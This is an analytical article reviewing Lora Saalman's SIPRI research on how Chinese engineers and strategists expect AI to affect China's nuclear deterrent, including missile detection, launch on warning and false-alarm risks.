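# Lora Saalman's SIPRI research on Chinese views of AI and nuclear deterrence

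## The works, their sources and China's nuclear force

Lora Saalman is an American scholar of nuclear weapons who reads Chinese military and technical literature in the original. Since 2018 she has studied how Chinese engineers and strategists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change China's nuclear deterrent, its ability to discourage an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. According to her works, they expect that AI could help a weaker nuclear power see further and react faster, but could also help a stronger one find the weaker side's missiles and destroy them before launch. Saalman (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, concluded that states in the weaker position may accept the risks of handing more work to machines because they consider being caught off guard worse.

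Saalman was the first US citizen to earn a doctorate from the Department of International Relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and she did all her coursework in Chinese. She has worked at the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy in Beijing, the Asia–Pacific Center for Security Studies in Honolulu and the EastWest Institute, a New York think tank. She is an associate senior fellow at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that works from open sources. SIPRI published all the works below except the first.

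- April 2018: "Fear of False Negatives: AI and China's Nuclear Posture", an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. From a survey of 904 Chinese texts Saalman argued that Chinese analysts worry most about an attack their sensors miss, while American analysts worry more about false alarms.
- October 2019: the SIPRI volume of essays on East Asia, the second of three regional volumes. Saalman edited it and wrote four of its 15 chapters.
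- June 2020: the final report of the same project. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, drew on regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka and a wider one in New York. They covered all the nuclear-armed states, with China as one case among several.
- October 2025: SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, which Saalman wrote with Su Fei, Wilfred Wan and Vladislav Chernavskikh. Its subject is how governments could turn a general promise of human control over nuclear decisions into working rules.
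- February 2026: Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, went through official documents and technical, media and industry reports for signs of AI in the nuclear policies and equipment of the three countries.

Other specialists have built on the early work. Elsa Kania, who wrote about China's nuclear command systems for the Institute for Security and Technology in 2020, said her work was based partly on Saalman's research, particularly the Bulletin article.

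### The 2019 volume and its authors

The 2019 volume stands out among these works because Chinese specialists make their case in it under their own names. It grew out of a workshop that SIPRI ran in Beijing on 6–7 September 2018 with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state research institute. Political, military, technical and academic experts came from China, Japan, South Korea, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. They held panel discussions, then split into smaller groups to work through scenarios in which military AI upsets a nuclear balance. Ten of the volume's 13 authors took part, and most of the essays expand on presentations given there.

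Five of the 13 contributors are Chinese. Li Xiang, whose essay deals most directly with China's missiles and submarines, was an assistant engineer at the China Shipbuilding Information Center. Liu Yangyue, who wrote on deterring cyberattacks, was an associate professor at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university in Changsha. Jiang Tianjiao, who wrote on how military AI changes the costs and rules of war, was an assistant professor at Shanghai International Studies University. He had a doctorate from Fudan University, where he specialised in arms control and regional security. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies, earned two degrees in biophysics before her doctorate in international relations. She contributed a long framework for classifying the effects of AI on relations between nuclear powers. Su Fei was a researcher at SIPRI and wrote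 on North and South Korea. The other four essays bear on China's own deterrent, though Liu's does so only through its discussion of cyberspace.

None of the five Chinese contributors listed a post in the foreign ministry or the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. The two Japanese contributors were a lieutenant colonel and a serving foreign ministry official. The Chinese essays are no less interesting as arguments, but Li, for example, was reasoning about Chinese nuclear strategy from the outside, with the same published literature that a foreign scholar would use. His footnotes cite American journalism and research papers.

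All the authors wrote in a personal capacity. Saalman edited the three essays that are most informative about Chinese thinking, those by Li, Jiang and Cai, and translated them from Chinese into English. She printed the Chinese phrase for the most important term in Li's essay next to her English translation, so readers of Chinese can check it.

### Two kinds of evidence

Much of what Saalman reports rests on her own reading of many Chinese technical papers. Besides the 904 texts, she reviewed more than 300 articles on hypersonic glide vehicles, weapons that separate from a rocket and then glide and manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. That review built on a database of 3,000 Chinese-language papers. Reading so many papers can show what engineers work on and with whom. Saalman could see, for instance, that Chinese teams had moved in about a decade from describing foreign research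 to building their own control models. But this method cannot show what the armed forces have bought or what a commander would do with it. A paper on steering a glider with a neural network (a program that learns from examples) may contribute to a weapon, but it may equally be student research that goes no further than a thesis.

The rest comes from what invited experts wrote or said. They explain their reasoning openly, including why an opponent with better surveillance would push China to keep its missiles on higher alert, which a paper on flight control would not normally cover. The weakness is that the organisers selected the experts, who spoke in front of foreigners, and Saalman reports their remarks without names. When "one Chinese expert" makes a striking claim about launch policy, a reader cannot find out whether the speaker had any experience with missile units.

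Neither the surveys nor the essays are statements of Chinese government policy. The 2026 report cites official documents, including two Chinese white papers from 2025, but Saalman found that Beijing's publications on its nuclear forces have tended to give guiding principles and few operational specifics. Most information on how China would command those forces still comes from secondary sources inside and outside the country. The Chinese experts whose fears are reported are academics, engineers and some serving or retired officers, and it is harder to determine how much of their concern reaches the leadership.

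### No first use and the need to survive an attack

China's declared policy is never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, known as no first use. The white papers of May and November 2025 both repeat this pledge. They also include an unconditional promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none, and describe China's nuclear force as kept at the "minimum level required for national security".

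A country that does not plan to strike first needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. It has to fear a disarming first strike, an attack meant to destroy its nuclear forces before it can use them. The 2019 volume borrows a definition of strategic stability based on freedom from this fear: a state of affairs in which countries are confident that their adversaries cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent. By that standard, a balance can become unstable if just one side loses confidence, without anyone firing or even building a nuclear weapon.

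A disarming strike could also be conventional. Chinese and Russian experts point to Conventional Prompt Global Strike, a US programme for fast, precise, non-nuclear strikes at very long range, and to the missile defences that might then stop any weapons that survived. This creates a problem for the no-first-use pledge, which, read literally, rules out a nuclear response to a conventional attack on China's nuclear force. A Chinese expert at the Beijing workshop came close to acknowledging this. The expert said that official policy had not changed, but that if American advances turned China's second strike into a "third strike", with China suffering one attack after another and losing its chance to retaliate, China would have to take countermeasures in advance.

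Saalman has her own doubts about how firm the pledge is, which she explained to the journalist Franz-Stefan Gady in *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China’s Nuclear Strategy* (2018). She said there were signs that people inside China had been discussing the policy for nearly a decade, and that outsiders would do better to watch which weapons China develops and deploys than to treat no first use as fixed. This is sensible advice on what to watch, but as a forecast it has not come true on paper, since both white papers seven years later kept the pledge.

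### A small force that hides

When the Bulletin article and the 2019 volume came out, outside estimates put China's arsenal at around 280 to 290 warheads, while Russia and the United States had several thousand each. Li describes a small retaliatory force built around mobile missiles that are hard to find and hit. China also has nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines. Such a force deters through what Li calls first-strike uncertainty, a term he takes from the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, who published an article on Chinese nuclear strategy in 2013. An attacker cannot be sure of destroying every Chinese nuclear weapon, and a single surviving warhead could destroy a city. China therefore only has to keep the attacker in doubt, without proving that a particular number of missiles would survive.

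An invented example shows why this can work for a small force and why it is fragile. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 missiles, and each outcome is independent, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent. Few leaders would attack at those odds. If the chance per missile rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all 50 rises to about 60 per cent, so a small improvement against each missile removes much of the doubt. China's real position could be worse because the outcomes may not be independent. An attacker who learns the rules by which one unit moves and hides also learns something about the others. Li worries that the United States could use AI to learn those rules.

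The force has since more than doubled. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that China had around 620 warheads as of January 2026. By then China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three large silo fields in the north and was completing 30 more silos in mountainous areas in the east. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) judge that China's arsenal is the fastest-growing among the nine nuclear-armed states. It remains comparatively small. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as Russia and the United States each hold in their stockpiles today.

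China's nuclear force has partly changed since the essays of 2018–19 described it. An argument about finding mobile launchers does not apply to silos, because silos don't move and satellites can photograph them. Silos instead protect a deterrent by giving an attacker more targets to hit, and their missiles may be launched before the attack arrives.

### Launching on warning, and the two ways a warning can fail

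That last possibility is called launch on warning, which means launching a retaliatory strike after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. The US government has claimed that China may be moving towards this posture, and the joint report of 2025 notes that the government counts the new silos as part of the evidence. China seems to have the equipment to support it. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite a US Defense Department assessment that China has large radars and infrared satellites able to detect incoming intercontinental missiles in time for a counterstrike. China can argue that launch on warning is consistent with no first use because the other side has already fired. But if the warning is wrong, China will have used nuclear weapons first without intending to.

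A warning system can fail in two ways. A false positive is a warning of an attack that is not happening, and it could start a nuclear war by mistake. In the best-known case, in 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. A false negative is a failure to detect a real attack, and a country could lose its deterrent before it knew that a war had begun. Making a given system's sensors more sensitive reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

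Saalman uses "false negative" a little more broadly than an engineer would. She told Gady that the idea rests on "not being able to anticipate and respond quickly enough" to an incoming attack. This includes slow decisions as well as sensors that fail to detect the attack, and a state that fears both has a reason to want faster machines at every step from radar detection to the launch order.

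## AI that finds missiles and submarines, and how China could answer

Li Xiang's essay in Saalman's 2019 volume describes the fear that AI could expose China's missiles to a first strike. Software that can recognise a face in a photograph can also recognise objects in satellite images, and the United States has many such images and long-range drones to gather more. Over time, the software would help American analysts work out the rules by which Chinese missile units deploy, the roads they take and the places they launch from. Washington would become confident that it could destroy China's missiles in a first strike, removing the uncertainty that protects China. China would then have to put its weapons on higher alert to keep its threat of retaliation credible. In a crisis, both governments would be more inclined to strike first.

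Li adds that AI would improve defences against any surviving missiles by helping to recognise warheads, calculate their paths and judge whether an interceptor had hit.

Li's claim that the uncertainty "would be eliminated" is the weakest step in the argument, because an adversary could know where a unit usually launches from without knowing where its launchers are at a given moment. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng made a more careful version of the argument in a 2018 report for Tsinghua University, which Saalman summarised in 2026. They thought AI could be dangerous even if it only weakened the credibility of retaliation, without destroying the basis of deterrence. By their argument, China could feel pressure to raise its alert level even if most of its missiles were safe.

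### The Missouri study

Li's main evidence that this has begun is a 2017 University of Missouri study. He reports that a model found Chinese missile positions in 42 minutes with about 90 per cent accuracy, while a person searching by eye would need nearly 60 hours. The numbers match the original paper, *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017), but the targets were anti-aircraft missile sites rather than nuclear missiles.

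The researchers trained a neural network on satellite pictures of known sites and used it to search a large part of south-eastern China. The network scanned about 19.6 million small image tiles and flagged about 9,300. A second program grouped neighbouring flags into a ranked list of about 2,100 candidates. Four people with no experience of imagery analysis then checked the list, taking 42 minutes on average. The 90 per cent is an F1 score, which combines the share of real sites that the searchers found with the share of their finds that were real. Searching by eye without the network gave almost the same score, so the gain was in speed.

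Surface-to-air missile sites are easy to recognise from above because they typically have four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post. The team identified sites by this layout even when no launch vehicles were visible, since crews move the vehicles between sites or store them under cover. It also warned that a single image often cannot show whether a site is active. An attacker hunting mobile nuclear missiles has to find the vehicle itself, and soon enough to hit it. A launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour would travel 35 kilometres in those 42 minutes.

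The journalist Jeremy Hsu reported that Curt Davis, one of the Missouri researchers, called it an open question how well such networks would work on mobile launchers and other small objects, which take up far fewer pixels. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) later detected the parts of a site separately and combined the results, but they were still looking for anti-aircraft missiles.

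Li had better evidence in a source he cites in his footnotes, a 2018 Reuters investigation. He uses it only for an American general's view that humans should control nuclear launches. According to DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program*, a summary by a US defence information centre, the investigation's main finding was that the US military was spending more on secret research into using AI to track and target mobile launchers "in North Korea and elsewhere". Two years later *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the American think tank FPRI, said the United States, China and Russia were all using this hunt as a model for bringing AI into their targeting. These sources support Li's view of what the Americans wanted to do, but his essay has much less evidence that they could do it.

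### How many launchers would survive

Suppose China has a larger force of 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, again independently. On average 10 survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. If the chance of destroying each launcher rises to 99 per cent, one survives on average, and the chance that none survives is about 37 per cent, so China would still probably have at least one launcher left.

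If the attacker relies on one learned rule for all the units, though, the outcomes are no longer independent, because they all depend on whether that rule is right. In the extreme case, there is a 90 per cent chance that every launcher is lost and a 10 per cent chance that every launcher survives. The average number of survivors is still 10, but the chance that none survives rises from 1 in 38,000 to 90 per cent.

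This is bad for China, but it carries a large risk for the attacker too. A failed attack would now leave 100 missiles instead of a handful. The attacker could test its software against peacetime movements, but China may have wartime plans that it never practises where satellites can see them, and one change of plan could spoil the predictions for every launcher at once. In September 2024 China fired a road-mobile intercontinental missile from Hainan island. The Federation of American Scientists' *Geolocating China's Unprecedented Missile Launch* points out that China does not normally test such missiles there and has no intercontinental missile brigade permanently on the island. Software trained only on movements around the home bases would probably not have predicted a launch from there. But this was a peacetime test, and it doesn't show that a launcher could make such a journey unseen during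 a crisis.

The workshop remark about a "third strike" fits the same arithmetic. If a first wave destroys 90 of the 100 launchers and a second destroys nine of the remaining ten, China has one missile left, and American missile defences need to stop only that one. Saalman does not specify which countermeasures the expert had in mind. Possible countermeasures include building more missiles, launching on warning, or even striking first, though striking first would mean abandoning the no-first-use pledge.

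### Submarines

Satellite cameras are of little use for finding a submerged submarine, so navies search for it mostly by sound. Li expects AI to help them collect and process a submarine's sound signature, the pattern of noise it makes, and underwater drones to get close enough to identify it. He cites a December 2018 request by the US Office of Naval Research for work on how changes in the ocean affect sound, including the use of AI on large sets of acoustic data. That research is at an early stage and far from enabling a navy to follow a particular Chinese submarine.

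Still, Chinese experts told Saalman that China's submarines are already vulnerable because their propulsion is relatively noisy and the South China Sea is shallow. Participants at the Beijing workshop also worried about American vessels, crewed and uncrewed, that monitor Chinese submarines around the island chains off China's coast and might collide with them. China has only six operational ballistic missile submarines. An attacker with an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each one would have a 53 per cent chance of destroying all six.

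One benefit Li sees is that a navy able to identify submarines better is less likely to sink a nuclear-armed one by mistake while hunting ordinary ones in a conventional war. But he points out that signals travel poorly under water, so it would be difficult to control an armed underwater drone or call it back.

### The detection debate in 2025 and 2026

Chinese specialists still disagree about how much AI changes the search for missiles or submarines. Alex Lewis Richter surveyed their writing in June 2025 for China Brief, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. A 2021 commentary in the Chinese military's newspaper warned that drone swarms could get through layered air defences and destroy China's means of retaliation before it could use them. According to a 2020 article in a Chinese journal of international studies, however, drones with conventional explosives cannot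 do much to a reinforced silo and would struggle to search mountain caves and other remote places for launchers.

The disagreement over submarines is similar. Some Chinese analysts think that cheap underwater drones could wait at the choke points submarines must pass through and then follow them. Others doubt that any navy could deploy enough drones to cover the sea. This objection is weaker at choke points, because drones waiting in a strait don't have to search an ocean, though they would miss a submarine that had already passed. Richter's source for the sceptical view on submarines is the same 2020 journal, so that view predates several years of rapid progress in AI. This progress has weakened the sceptics' point about silos least, because better software doesn't make a small warhead more powerful.

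Image search has certainly improved since Li wrote. In her 2026 report Saalman lists several Chinese examples:

- China equipped its Jilin-1 commercial satellite with AI in 2022, and it reportedly identified small objects with 95 per cent precision.
- Another satellite with AI on board tracked the American aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman.
- A radar satellite, the Taijing-4 03, photographed the US naval base at Norfolk. It is thought to belong to a group of five with AI processors for identifying targets quickly.

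Iran has also used a Chinese company's AI-processed images to target US bases during a war, according to an American intelligence assessment that Khomenko describes in *China's AI Satellites Are Helping Iran Hunt US Bases, Intelligence Warns* (2026).

However, a base does not move, and a carrier is more than 300 metres long and has nothing to hide behind. The Jilin-1 figure is more relevant to launchers, but it measures precision, the share of reported objects that were real, so a satellite can score 95 per cent and still miss most of the objects present. None of these cases comes close to finding every launcher in a dispersed nuclear force at once. Radar satellites should probably worry China most, because they work at night and through cloud, when a launcher might otherwise move unseen.

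In a June 2025 paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer thought that large and varied arsenals would probably stay relatively secure for now, because even with AI an attacker needs a great many weapons to destroy silo fields, submarines and scattered airbases. Smaller arsenals, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, could become more vulnerable. China is moving out of that group, and Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest that worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for its build-up. If they are right, China has answered Li's problem partly by building more missiles and silos, which he did not propose.

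### Hiding better

Li would start with diplomacy. He wants China and the United States to exchange information about AI in strategic weapons and to accept that each is vulnerable to the other. But he thought the hostile tone of the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government's statement of its nuclear policy, made this difficult, so he turned to what the weaker side could do alone.

Most of his suggestions use AI to counter AI. Planners could study the patterns of satellite reconnaissance and design missile routes around them. Units could make more use of camouflage, jamming and deception. Submarines could become quieter and patrol a wider area, and missiles could carry more powerful decoys to confuse defences. Most of these options would protect the force without putting any weapons on higher alert, which weakens his own claim that China would have to raise its alert level.

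Deception could cost China less than it costs an attacker. If China placed 300 convincing dummies among 100 real launchers, an attacker unable to tell them apart would have to hit 400 targets. Li notes that the Missouri method had trouble with camouflaged positions. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that Washington also invest in deception, to counter China's own AI surveillance at sea and in space.

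Chen and Zhu, whose report Saalman describes, go further than Li. Besides deception and adversarial networks, which can generate false data to fool a recognition program, they mention attacking the enemy's detection devices. That would be far more dangerous than hiding, because if China disabled American satellites during a crisis to protect its missiles, Washington could easily take it for the start of a war. Chen and Zhu warn that such measures could intensify the rivalry and lead to accidental escalation.

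Jiang Tianjiao, writing in the same 2019 volume as Li, thought that people had probably exaggerated AI's power to overturn military strategy, as they had with cyber technology. He shared some of Li's fear, and wrote that AI combined with drones and satellite sensing could expose a country's strategic forces and so reduce the uncertainty on which stability depends. But he argued that although an algorithm may help to defeat an opponent, deterrence means influencing the opponent's leaders, who have their own histories, biases and quarrelling bureaucracies. He also expected the technology to spread faster than the major powers anticipated, so no country would keep its advantage for long.

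Jiang's remark that AI was "still in its infancy" is out of date, so his judgement that it was overrated looks weaker. The political argument is more convincing. An American president with a 90 per cent chance of destroying China's whole force would still have to decide whether to accept a 10 per cent chance of losing several cities, and better image recognition doesn't make that decision easier. But Chinese planners cannot count on the president being cautious.

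### Gliders, swarms and the question of offence

China could also try to make sure that the missiles it does launch get through, for example by using hypersonic glide vehicles. At hypersonic speeds, the forces on a glider change quickly and in ways that engineers' equations capture poorly. Many of the Chinese papers Saalman reviewed use a neural network to estimate what the equations miss, so the control system can correct the flight as it goes. Other teams use algorithms modelled on bee colonies to work out how the vehicle is behaving, or try to steer several gliders as a formation.

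Saalman found that only one of the more than 300 papers focused explicitly on intercepting gliders. Most of the others were about getting past missile defences, whereas a decade earlier Chinese authors had written mainly about countermeasures. She concluded that China was shifting towards an offensive posture, regardless of its official doctrine.

The papers do not quite support this. Counting only one paper understates the defensive work, since Saalman's footnotes list at least three others on tracking gliders or predicting their paths, which a defender must do before intercepting them. In 2026 she also mentioned reported work at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy on using AI to predict a glider's course. Some of the most sensitive research on interception may never appear in open journals.

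She also reads two technical phrases as signs of long range. One is "near space", a band of altitude that indicates little about how far a weapon flies. The other is "global approximation", which in control engineering normally describes how well a neural network can imitate an unknown function across all its inputs and has nothing to do with distance.

The larger difficulty is that getting past missile defences helps retaliation as much as a first strike. A country that expects to retaliate with a handful of surviving missiles has the most reason to want each one to get through, and Li recommends better penetration for this purpose. Saalman's stronger evidence is a 2018 paper in which Chinese engineers justify the gliders by the need to overcome the defences around aircraft carrier groups and strategic command centres. That suggests attack, though it fits a conventional war over Taiwan at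 least as well as a nuclear first strike. To tell whether China's nuclear posture was becoming more offensive, one would want to know which gliders carry nuclear warheads, how accurate they are against American silos and how quickly they could launch.

Her work on drone swarms describes a more immediate danger. The Chinese authors she read discuss swarms mainly for hunting submarines and overcoming air defences. Saalman thought China could also use cheap drones to track American ships and submarines, or even to block them. Some of those vessels might carry nuclear weapons, and if a drone collided with one, it could look like an attack on the American deterrent.

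The evidence for this has improved since 2019, when Saalman could point mostly to research papers, funding programmes and press reports of large underwater drones in development. By 2026 she could cite purchase records from 2020, in which Chinese military units and state institutes ordered parts for aerial swarms and the armed forces' Strategic Support Force ordered underwater vehicles. These records show that the buyers wanted the equipment, but not what they wanted it for, because an underwater drone that can follow an American submarine can also guard the waters around China's own submarines. Saalman allowed for such defensive use in 2019, when she wrote that better surveillance might ease some of China's fear of a surprise attack.

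## Warning systems that miss an attack

If China cannot count on enough of its missiles surviving an attack, it can try to detect the attack and act before it lands, which depends on its warning system. Saalman's best-known claim is that the Chinese worry about false negatives (missed attacks), while Americans worry about false positives (false alarms). The missed attack she mainly has in mind is a strike so stealthy, fast and precise that China's sensors do not detect it. She repeated the claim in a chapter of the 2019 volume, adding that Russians have similar misgivings.

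The United States and China have good reasons to worry about different warning failures. The United States keeps a large share of its warheads on submarines that are very hard to find, so it could miss an attack on its silos and still retaliate. It also keeps hundreds of missiles ready to launch within minutes, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. China has had far fewer weapons to lose. Most outside analysts say that for decades it also stored its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, which left more time to discover a mistake. If this explains the difference, Chinese analysts should worry more about false alarms as China puts more missiles on alert.

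### The 904 texts

Saalman reviewed articles, papers and books, some technical and some strategic, by authors at a wide range of universities and institutes. Among the institutions she names are the China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that makes radars, and the tactical weapons division of the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which builds rockets and missiles. She also names a laboratory for special optical fibres and a department of the military's National Defence University that deals with information operations and command training. Several of these institutions have close ties to the armed forces, but the radar company, for example, does not decide when China would launch its missiles.

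Most of the work Saalman describes is fairly ordinary research on using AI to find faults in equipment, run training systems and simulations, and process sensor data. She thinks none of it is necessarily destabilising.

In the 2019 chapter, Saalman does not say how she found the 904 texts, which years they cover or how she judged what an author was worried about. She also does not say how many discuss nuclear weapons, missed attacks or false alarms. Without this information, nobody can repeat the survey or tell whether most of the texts express a fear of missed attacks or only a few dozen do.

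Saalman's chapter also ties the survey less closely to the famous claim than later writers have. Richter and Tom cite the Bulletin article as finding that the 904 texts were mainly about solving false negatives. In the chapter, Saalman uses the texts to show what Chinese engineers work on, and bases the contrast with the United States on "official and unofficial documents". The only Chinese source she cites in that passage is a 2012 article about speeding up construction of a strategic warning system. She cites nothing for the American half of the comparison, and she did not survey American papers in the same way.

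It is plausible that Western experts worry about AI reporting an attack that isn't there. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, is a recent example of this concern. But American engineers also write a great deal about missed attacks, and the United States is building new satellites largely because its older ones could lose track of a hypersonic glider. A fair test would compare the two countries' engineers with each other, and do the same for their strategists.

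A search for papers on AI may also exaggerate how much researchers worry about missed attacks compared with false alarms. Researchers who propose a new detection method usually start with something existing systems fail to detect, because that failure is the reason to fund the method. Radar engineers everywhere also tend to set an acceptable rate of false alarms first, then try to detect as many targets as they can within it. A paper written this way will be mostly about missed targets, even if its author takes false alarms seriously.

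Saalman also cites Li's essay and the remark at the Beijing workshop about a "third strike", which both show that Chinese experts fear losing their weapons to a first strike. This is slightly different from fearing that warning systems will miss an attack, since China could detect an attack on radar and still lose its missiles.

### Pressure to respond quickly

Saalman's argument about where this fear could lead starts from her view that Chinese analysts see China's early warning as weak and the United States as getting better at fast, precise attacks. They worry about American projects such as Conventional Prompt Global Strike and the X-37B, an uncrewed spaceplane. The United States had not yet deployed a weapon from the strike programme when she wrote, so the analysts were reacting to plans and tests. Saalman told Gady that the worry about being caught off guard by the latest technology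 had taken many forms over the years. She thought it partly explained why China tends to respond to a new American or Russian weapon with a similar one of its own.

A country that expects very little warning will want to act on it quickly. The Chinese government said in its 2015 white paper on military strategy that it would improve early warning, command and control, and "rapid response" so that its nuclear force could survive and deter. Saalman expected this to bring more AI and automation into Chinese military systems, but she acknowledged to Gady that "rapid response" is a vague term. It could mean getting mobile launchers out of their garrisons sooner, which would be fairly harmless, or launching before the enemy's missiles land.

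The phrase "rapid response" disappeared from the 2019 white paper. Drawing on a further 400 technical texts that she had not yet written up, Saalman argued that the idea was still present in practice. She seems to have been right not to read much into the omission, since the white paper of November 2025, quoted in her 2026 report, again promises "rapid response" alongside early warning and command and control. Richter and Tom point out that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, also called for rapid response and for keeping land-based missiles on high alert, but contained very little about false alarms.

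Saalman argues that as fighting speeds up, commanders come under what the 2019 volume calls "strategic time pressure" and hand more of the work to machines. China might then adopt launch on warning, with software reading the sensors and preparing the response. A system built never to miss an attack (a false negative) could report one that was not happening (a false positive). SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) adds that a state may move towards launch on warning simply because it fears falling behind in AI.

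In 2019 there was little evidence that China was automating launch on warning. Saalman wrote only of "allegations" that it was, citing a book of Russian and Chinese essays on nuclear risk and a 2014 paper of her own. Launch on warning doesn't require AI. The United States and the Soviet Union could both do it during the Cold War, with computers far less powerful than a modern phone.

The argument also has a gap, because launch on warning is useless against an attack that nobody detects. It helps a government that sees the missiles but decides too slowly. Saalman uses "false negative" broadly enough to cover both problems, but they have different solutions. To deal with an undetected attack, China would need better sensors or weapons that can survive an attack without any warning. It could also build a system that retaliates automatically after nuclear explosions on its territory, which would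 be far more alarming than launch on warning.

Conventional weapons make launch on warning even harder to reconcile with China's declared policy of no first use. A satellite can detect a rocket's flame but not what kind of warhead it carries. If the United States fired conventional missiles at Chinese silos and China launched its nuclear missiles in reply, China would have used nuclear weapons first even though the alarm was correct. Better launch detection would not solve this problem.

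Some Chinese scholars share Saalman's more hopeful view that better surveillance could calm China's fears. In the 2018 report that warned about AI and mobile launchers, Chen and Zhu also argued that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when rival powers don't trust each other. Zhang Dongdong, then at Dalian Maritime University, wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Chatham House thinks AI could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Elsa Kania, in the Nautilus Institute's *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, also thought new technology could steady China by giving it more confidence in its command systems, though she worried about relying on complex and untested equipment.

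Better warning would make a crisis less dangerous only if China used the extra minutes to check the alarm. If China used them to launch earlier, the crisis would become more dangerous. Saalman adds that China's fears also come from its assumptions about American intentions, which radar cannot measure.

### What a looser threshold costs

A warning system has to distinguish flashes and radar echoes that come from missiles from those that don't. Suppose that it scores every event, raises the alarm when a score passes a threshold, and records 10,000 harmless events a year, such as sunlight glinting off clouds or satellite launches. All the numbers in this example are invented.

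| System | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, strict threshold | 20 per cent | one in ten years |
| One sensor, loose threshold | 2 per cent | ten a year |
| A better sensor or model, strict threshold | 2 per cent | one in ten years |
| Two sensors with loose thresholds that must agree | about 4 per cent | one in a hundred years |

Loosening the threshold on the same sensor cuts missed attacks to a tenth but multiplies false alarms by 100. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, about one alarm in 130 is real under the strict threshold and about one in 10,000 under the loose one. Officers who saw ten false alarms a year would probably learn to dismiss them, and might dismiss a real one too.

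If a crisis raises the chance of an attack in the coming week to 5 per cent, an alarm during that week is about 95 per cent likely to be real under the strict threshold, but only about 20 per cent likely under the loose one. Leaders relying on the loose system would be most inclined to believe an alarm during a crisis, even though it would probably be false.

A better sensor or model distinguishes missiles from harmless events more accurately, so unlike a looser threshold, it can reduce missed attacks without adding false alarms. But a government worried mainly about missed attacks could also loosen the threshold on its new system, and end up with as many false alarms as before.

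AI could plausibly provide such an improvement against ordinary ballistic missiles, because their launches produce a great deal of heat and many countries test them. It is less likely to help against the attack Saalman says Chinese analysts fear most, a large stealthy strike on China. Nobody has recordings of such a strike that could be used to train a model or measure how often it would miss one. Software also cannot recover a signal that the sensor never picked up. SIPRI warns that relying more on AI could increase both kinds of error.

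The last row of the table shows why armed forces use two sensors. If each one wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will flag the same harmless event only once in a million. But requiring both to agree means missing a few more attacks, because either sensor can block the alarm. It also delays the warning, because an infrared satellite can see a missile soon after launch but a ground radar cannot see it until it rises above the horizon. An intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive.

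### Chinese research on false alarms

The US military requires two types of sensor, usually infrared satellites and radar, to confirm a missile attack before it would launch a retaliatory strike. This rule is known as dual phenomenology. In their April 2026 article for China Brief, Richter and Tom find that China has built the satellites and radars it would need for the same rule, but think it probably doesn't require the two to agree.

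Their main reason is Chinese interest in data fusion, which combines readings from many sensors into a single assessment, often with machine learning. Researchers linked to a missile test complex at Korla, in the western region of Xinjiang, have tried to use fusion to make missile detection faster and more automatic. Other researchers affiliated with the military published similar work in 2017 and 2018. Fusion can smooth out noise and keep working when one sensor fails. But officers who see only the final assessment may not know whether satellites and radar both detected a missile, or whether one faulty sensor outweighed the rest. If the same software misinterprets both the satellite and radar data, the errors are no longer independent and the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies.

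Richter and Tom cite Saalman's finding to support their argument that China puts speed first. They also mention a director at a Rocket Force research academy who received praise in 2025 for removing security measures that slowed command and control. That praise is a more direct sign of what the military values than a paper on detection, but Richter and Tom do not say what the measures were. Some may have guarded against spies or hackers and had little to do with false alarms.

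Much of their other evidence shows Chinese researchers working hard on false positives. Engineers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and, in 2020, reviewed ways to suppress them. Another team proposed comparing several radar scans before declaring a detection. In 2021, an author in the armed forces' newspaper warned against automating nuclear retaliation, citing the Soviet alarm of 1983 and a 1980 incident in which a faulty computer chip made American screens show a Soviet attack. In 2024, Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel at Tsinghua University, argued that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Richter and Tom read this as an indirect criticism of China's posture.

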